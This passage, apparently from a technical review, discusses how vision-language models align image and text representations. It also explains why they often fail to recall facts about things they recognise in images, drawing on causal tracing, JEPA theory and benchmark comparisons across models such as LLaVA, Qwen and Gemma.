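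They also reran a method by Schnaus and colleagues that uses no matching image-caption pairs. It takes images from one half of a collection and captions from the other, then looks for a rotation that lines up the two clouds of points. With DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the resulting map gave the right class for 83.4% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 10% by chance.

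This is very good evidence that the two models already had a similar layout, because the map was made without examples of which caption belongs to which image. The similarity is again coarse, because the ten classes include things as different as frogs and ships. With 100 ImageNet classes, the right class was among the top five guesses only 47.6% of the time.

The results from text-free encoders do not explain why the layouts are similar. The similarity may come from the objects themselves, but people also choose what to photograph and tend to write about the same things. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement about broad categories unsurprising when both kinds of data come from the internet. These studies also do not show how much each explanation contributes. Han and colleagues varied the text and the encoder but not the adapter. The rotation tests used one vector per image, whereas a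 vision-language model receives hundreds of visual tokens.

### Next-token prediction as a joint-embedding objective

Balestriero and LeCun offer a theory of why language models only partly align with vision. They start from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar vectors to two "views" of the same thing, while another part of the loss stops all the vectors from becoming identical. Two captions of one scene by different people share little except the scene, but if the views are two masked copies of one caption, they also share its wording, which has no counterpart in the image.

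Balestriero and LeCun prove that an image JEPA and a text JEPA trained separately will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their views pair up the same scenes. Both networks then solve the same problem. The proof assumes a finite number of scenes, observations that fully determine their scene, perfect training, and a best solution that is unique up to rotation. For a particular type of JEPA, they also prove that views made from a single observation can lead the network to use some dimensions for wording or lighting. Those dimensions cannot align with anything in the other modality.

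To connect this to language models, they write the next-token loss for a context *c* and the actual next token *y* as

$$-\ln p(y \mid c) = -h(c) \cdot w_y + \ln \sum_v e^{h(c) \cdot w_v}$$

where *h*(*c*) is the context's vector and $w_v$ is the output vector for token *v*. The first term rewards similarity between the context and its next token, and the second keeps the vectors from collapsing together. This is exact, but any softmax classifier has the same form, so it reveals little by itself about language models.

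A text and its continuation share an author and a style, so Balestriero and LeCun expect a language model to use dimensions to represent style and therefore align less well with images. This argument is a heuristic, because their theorem about wasted dimensions assumes a single encoder for both views, and next-token prediction does not have one. They treat the claim as a prediction to test.

The researchers trained the same 33-million-parameter network in different ways on five human-written captions for each of 29,000 photographs. They then compared each version with DINOv2 by fitting a rotation on 1,014 photograph-caption pairs and using it to find the right caption for each photograph in 1,000 new pairs.

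| Text training | Nearest-neighbour score | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one image | 0.232 | 24.6% |
| JEPA, masked parts of one caption | 0.132 | 13.3% |
| Next-token prediction | 0.122 | 11.8% |
| Next-token prediction on pairs of captions | 0.132 | 13.7% |

The last row is a control for grouping captions by image, which identifies the ones that describe the same scene. Giving a next-token predictor this information helped only slightly, so the objective itself matters, although the researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA in the first row.

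They repeated the comparison with a 109-million-parameter network and texts for 940 million web images. On Huh and colleagues' benchmark, the JEPA scored 0.184, compared with 0.111 for next-token prediction on the same texts and 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B. A JEPA trained on 21.6 million samples scored 0.109, nearly as high as next-token prediction trained on 900 million samples.

The comparison with Qwen is less fair than the one between objectives. For each web image, two of the three texts came from an automatic captioner that uses a CLIP encoder, so they already reflected information from images. In a smaller experiment, replacing these texts with paraphrases made without a captioner lowered the JEPA's score from 0.107 to 0.060. The benchmark also uses ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection about coarse agreement applies too.

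A low alignment score doesn't necessarily make a language model hard to connect to an image encoder. Balestriero and LeCun show that the next-token loss determines the context vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Stretching changes which vectors are nearest neighbours but loses no information, so an ordinary linear adapter could in principle undo it.

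But a more flexible adapter has a drawback. Balestriero and LeCun also built a captioner by training a decoder to turn text vectors back into captions, then giving it image vectors instead. They fitted three kinds of map between the two spaces on 30,000 pairs from Flickr and tested each on new images from Flickr and another collection, COCO. Higher caption scores are better.

| Map from image to text vectors | Flickr | COCO |
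|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map did slightly better on Flickr but much worse on COCO. Apparently, a flexible adapter can learn peculiarities of its training pairs, which carry over to new datasets less well than the layout the two spaces already share. The text vectors in this experiment came from a JEPA, so a language model trained on next-token prediction may still need the unrestricted map.

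## Can the model use what it knows about something it sees?

A vision-language model may name the Eiffel Tower in a photograph but give the wrong year when asked "When did this tower open?", even though its language model answers correctly when the question includes the name. A visual token can resemble the right word without triggering the computation that the word would trigger. Researchers have traced that computation in some detail in text models.

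### How a text model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The method adds noise to the vectors for a name, which destroys the answer, and then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", but only 0.001 once noise is added to the name. Restoring the activations at the last token of the name was usually most effective. In the early layers, this no longer brought the answer back if the MLPs were held at their noisy outputs, so recall depends heavily on those MLPs.

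Causal tracing shows where the information is, but not how it moves through the model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking attention between chosen positions over a few layers at a time. The experiments used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 predicted correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple", and a similar number for GPT-J.

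Researchers found three steps in how a model recalls a fact about a named subject. First, MLPs in the early layers add related information to the vector at the last token of the name. When the researchers applied the logit lens to this vector in later layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. Blocking this transfer cut the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Third, attention heads at the last position extract the answer from the name's vector. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%.

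Models can also reach an answer in other ways. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe attention heads that respond only to the relation and raise the scores of many answers that fit it. But early processing at the name seems common. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, including two that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

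### Why an image needs an extra step

A question about a photograph may contain no name for the early MLPs to process. Suppose the picture shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question asks which country it is in. The model has to identify the glacier before it can recall the country, Argentina. If it identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, the early MLPs that would have added "Argentina" to a written name have already run.

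Text models face a similar problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" According to *Before the Word* (2026), Biran and colleagues found that models identify the inventor in early layers but take the second step, finding the mother, in later ones. Back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

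Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, had already found that models recall less about things they recognise in images than about the same things named in text. They suggested that identifying the subject uses up part of the model's capacity and leaves too little for recall. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, propose more specifically that the model identifies the subject too late to use the layers that recall facts.

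### Fourteen models compared with their text versions

Venhoff and colleagues took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write factual questions about their subjects. They first asked each vision-language model to identify the subject of the image, and discarded the question if it could not. They then compared its answers on 1,000 questions with those of its original language model, which received the subject's name instead of the image. The table shows eight of the 14 models, with accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the models reasoned step by step before answering.

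| Model | Name | Image | Name, step by step | Image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, far more than chance could explain. A drop of two or three points, like Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, could easily be noise. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o learned from images and text together from the start, so they have no separate text-only version.

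Fine-tuning may have caused part of the LLaVA drop by damaging some of the language model's knowledge. Comparing LLaVA with the original language model can't separate this damage from trouble with images. The comparison for LLaVA-1.5 also used Llama-2-chat as the original, but *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) lists its language model as Vicuna, another chatbot built on Llama. A cleaner comparison would test the same vision-language model twice, once with the name and once with the image.

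### Evidence that recognition comes too late

To find the layers that matter for recall, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or to the visual tokens and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones. For each attention or MLP block *b* in layer ℓ, they then estimated its importance at token *t* as

$$a_{\ell,b}(t) = \Big| \sum_d G_{\ell,b}(t,d)\,\big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,b}(t,d) - H^{\text{noisy}}_{\ell,b}(t,d)\big) \Big|$$

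Here *H* is the block's output, *d* runs over its dimensions, and *G* is the gradient of the difference in predictions. A block scores highly if the noise changed its output in a direction that affects the answer.

All the text models relied mainly on the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern when they received an image, except that the early activity was at the visual tokens instead of the name. The LLaVA models relied only on the later layers at the last position. The analysis covered only questions that each model answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can recall some facts without the early step.

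The researchers also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a photograph showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout. The probes were given the average activation over the words of the question, not the visual tokens, so they show at which layer the object's identity reaches the question. The visual tokens may contain it in much earlier layers. That would fit Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens often resemble relevant words as soon as they enter the language model.

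In the most direct test, Venhoff and colleagues took three LLaVA models and chose 100 questions for each that it got wrong and its text counterpart got right. They took the outputs of the text model's early MLPs at the name and inserted them into the early layers of the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

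This supports the claim that the LLaVA models lack what the early MLPs normally provide. However, the inserted outputs came from a model that had received the name, so they may have contained the answer itself. The researchers also chose the position by estimating where the insertion would move the prediction furthest towards the text model's answer, which gives that position an advantage over a random one.

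Back-patching gives the early layers another chance to process an image that the model has already recognised, so it should have helped if timing were the whole problem, but it recovered only 13%. The late activations at image positions may be in a form that the early MLPs can't use, or the researchers may have copied them between the wrong layers. Either way, the evidence that these models lack the early step is stronger than the evidence that late recognition alone is the reason.

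### What more training and written reasoning can repair

Qwen2.5-VL connects its image encoder to its language model with an adapter, as the LLaVA models do, but its training included more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this training is why it lost little or nothing. If so, extensive multimodal training can fix the problem without changing the design.

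This study does not show that the missing next-token loss on images causes the fault, because the researchers did not compare otherwise similar models trained with and without such a loss. A text loss could also teach early recognition, because its gradient reaches the visual tokens through attention. If many training questions need facts about pictured things, identifying those things in time for the early MLPs lowers the loss. LLaVA's much smaller training set may have contained too few such questions.

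Prompting the model to answer step by step is an easier remedy. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is ordinary text, and the early MLPs can process it as the model continues. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained nine points this way, and Pixtral-12B overtook its text version. But LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, and the researchers note that this kind of prompt often made answers less structured.

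Repaired recall doesn't explain all of the gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 15 points, although it had almost no gap to close and seemed to recognise objects early. Writing out the reasoning must also help in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it answers.

### Tests on newer models

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, by asking each one about the same subjects with and without naming them. In 13 to 21% of cases, the model recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. In 37 to 64% of cases, the model recognised the subject but answered wrongly both times.

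Gemma-3-12B was among these models, although it had shown no overall gap in the earlier study. Both results can be true, because Vo and colleagues counted only questions where giving the name corrected the model's answer, while an average also includes questions where the model did better with the image. Their recognition test was also easier, because the model had to say yes to "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" and no to three wrong names, which it might manage without being able to produce the name. They caution that their labels describe how a model behaved on these tests and may not identify the cause of an error.

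Models that reason at length before they answer seem to fail mostly at identifying the subject of an image, a step that comes before using what they know about it. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from identifying the wrong subject. Replacing the image with the subject's name fixed 84.9% of those, or roughly two-thirds of all errors.

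Models often failed to connect an image to what they knew because they hadn't put a key detail into words. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts but not others, and inserted a sentence into its failed reasoning before the point where it proposed a wrong answer. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The researchers kept only clues from which another language model could name the subject without the image. The gain therefore shows that the models could use their knowledge once someone had turned the right detail into text, but it is weaker evidence of how well they process the image.

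### Things that have no name

A model might do badly with things it cannot name even when the question requires no facts about them. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* by marking a point on an object in one photograph and having models pick the matching point, out of four, on a similar object in another. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame, did not. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3VL-8B got 65.3% of the named points right and 47.9% of the unnamed ones.

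The researchers also compared the activations at the marked patches directly and chose the option most similar to the reference. This method correctly matched 68.6% of the named points and 61.6% of the unnamed ones, so the activations contained much of the information needed to match the unnamed points, even when the model's answers didn't reflect it.

The difference was larger for drawings. The next table compares familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, with computer-generated squiggles. The last column gives the result of comparing activations at the best-performing layer. Chance is 25%.

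| Model | Shapes | Direct answer | Step by step | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | Familiar | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | Familiar | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

Written reasoning made the larger model worse on squiggles, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions of them. But squiggles are also harder to tell apart than stars and circles, as the last column shows, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of names.

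Shahgir and colleagues taught the models names for the squiggles, using single images and no matching tasks. Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy at matching the squiggles rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with people's names and 86.0% with words for ordinary objects. Gemma3-4B also improved with every kind of name, but did best with random strings. After training, the models' reasoning included steps such as "REF is a brick and Choice D is a brick". Practice with the shapes may also have improved the visual features, but it seems clear that the names themselves helped.

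But a model can also learn to compare images without naming what is in them. When Qwen3VL-2B was instead trained directly on 1,000 pairs of matching squiggles, it got 98.7% right on new squiggles of the same complexity. It also got 99.0% right on simple mazes, which were not in that training, and 62.8% on the most complex mazes. The training task was multiple choice with answers in text, which is further evidence that a model can learn to use visual detail without predicting image tokens.

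This result is consistent with training on captions, which name things far more often than they compare unnamed shapes. The caption loss therefore rewards learning to map an image to a word more than learning to compare shapes directly. Shahgir and colleagues likewise conclude that the failures come from a learned shortcut, not a basic limit of the architecture.

### Visual knowledge that does not reach text

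*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tests the reverse problem, whether a model that has learned to process images can use that ability when it has only text. The model has to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the picture or the code that draws it, which lists every line by its coordinates, in random order. The shapes are easy to tell apart in the picture, but from the code the model has to work out which lines join up and at what angles.

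The researchers compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral language models with versions later trained to process images. The vision-trained versions did well when given the picture, but when given the code they did no better than the text-only ones, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also probed the models' activations and found no more information about the shapes in the vision-trained versions than in the text-only ones.

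This could mean that text training had already taught the models as much about shapes as they could learn. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to process the code as the original model processes the picture. At the position where the answer begins, they minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{Kd} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \left\lVert \hat{h}_\ell^{\text{code}} - \hat{h}_\ell^{\text{image}} \right\rVert^2$$

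where *K* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the activation vectors, and the hats mean that each vector has been scaled to length one. The training never mentioned counting and included at most four shapes per drawing. Yet the copy was usually better at counting shapes from code, even with up to eight of them, although its gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The original model therefore had useful visual processing that its ordinary training had not connected to text.

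The study covers one artificial task and two families of models that learned language before they learned to process images. Wu, Wu and colleagues' results suggest that visual training may carry over to text more readily when a model learns from images and text together from the start, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

### What the language layers can do for an image

The language layers are not merely passive readers of the encoder's output. Takishita and colleagues tested how well LLaVA models identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, which is hard to recognise without seeing the rest of the cat. They applied the logit lens to the patches showing the part and recorded how highly its name ranked among all the words in the vocabulary *V*:

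$$r = 1 - \frac{\ln(\text{rank})}{\ln |V|}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a word in eighth place scores 0.80, about the average for the unaltered models. The researchers then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model barely changed the score, because the encoder had already supplied the context. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model caused a large drop. But when they blocked it only in the encoder, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score was close to normal, so the language layers had largely made up for the missing context.

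The language model still received informative input because the encoder processed the surrounding patches normally. A patch showing an ear, for example, could contain information from its neighbours that identified the animal as a cat. The score also depends on the best patch in each region. It shows only that the information is readable, not that the model would use it in an answer.

When the encoder works normally, the later language layers change visual tokens little. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. When they replaced the visual tokens at one layer with those from a much earlier layer, the captions kept nearly the same meaning. Doing the same to text tokens changed the output more as the distance between the layers grew.

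They also removed all the visual tokens after a chosen layer. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions when the tokens were removed at a fairly early layer, but it needed them until a much later layer to write captions, probably because it uses the image again for each word it writes. Further training restored some of the lost performance, but less when the tokens had been removed very early.

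These results are compatible with the failures of recall. To describe what is visible, or choose an answer about it, the model may need little more than the encoder has already extracted. Recalling when a tower opened requires information that is not in the picture. In a text model, the early layers add that information to the representation of the tower's name. If visual tokens pass through those layers almost unchanged, as they seem to in LLaVA-1.5, the model can describe the tower well and still fail to recall the year it opened.
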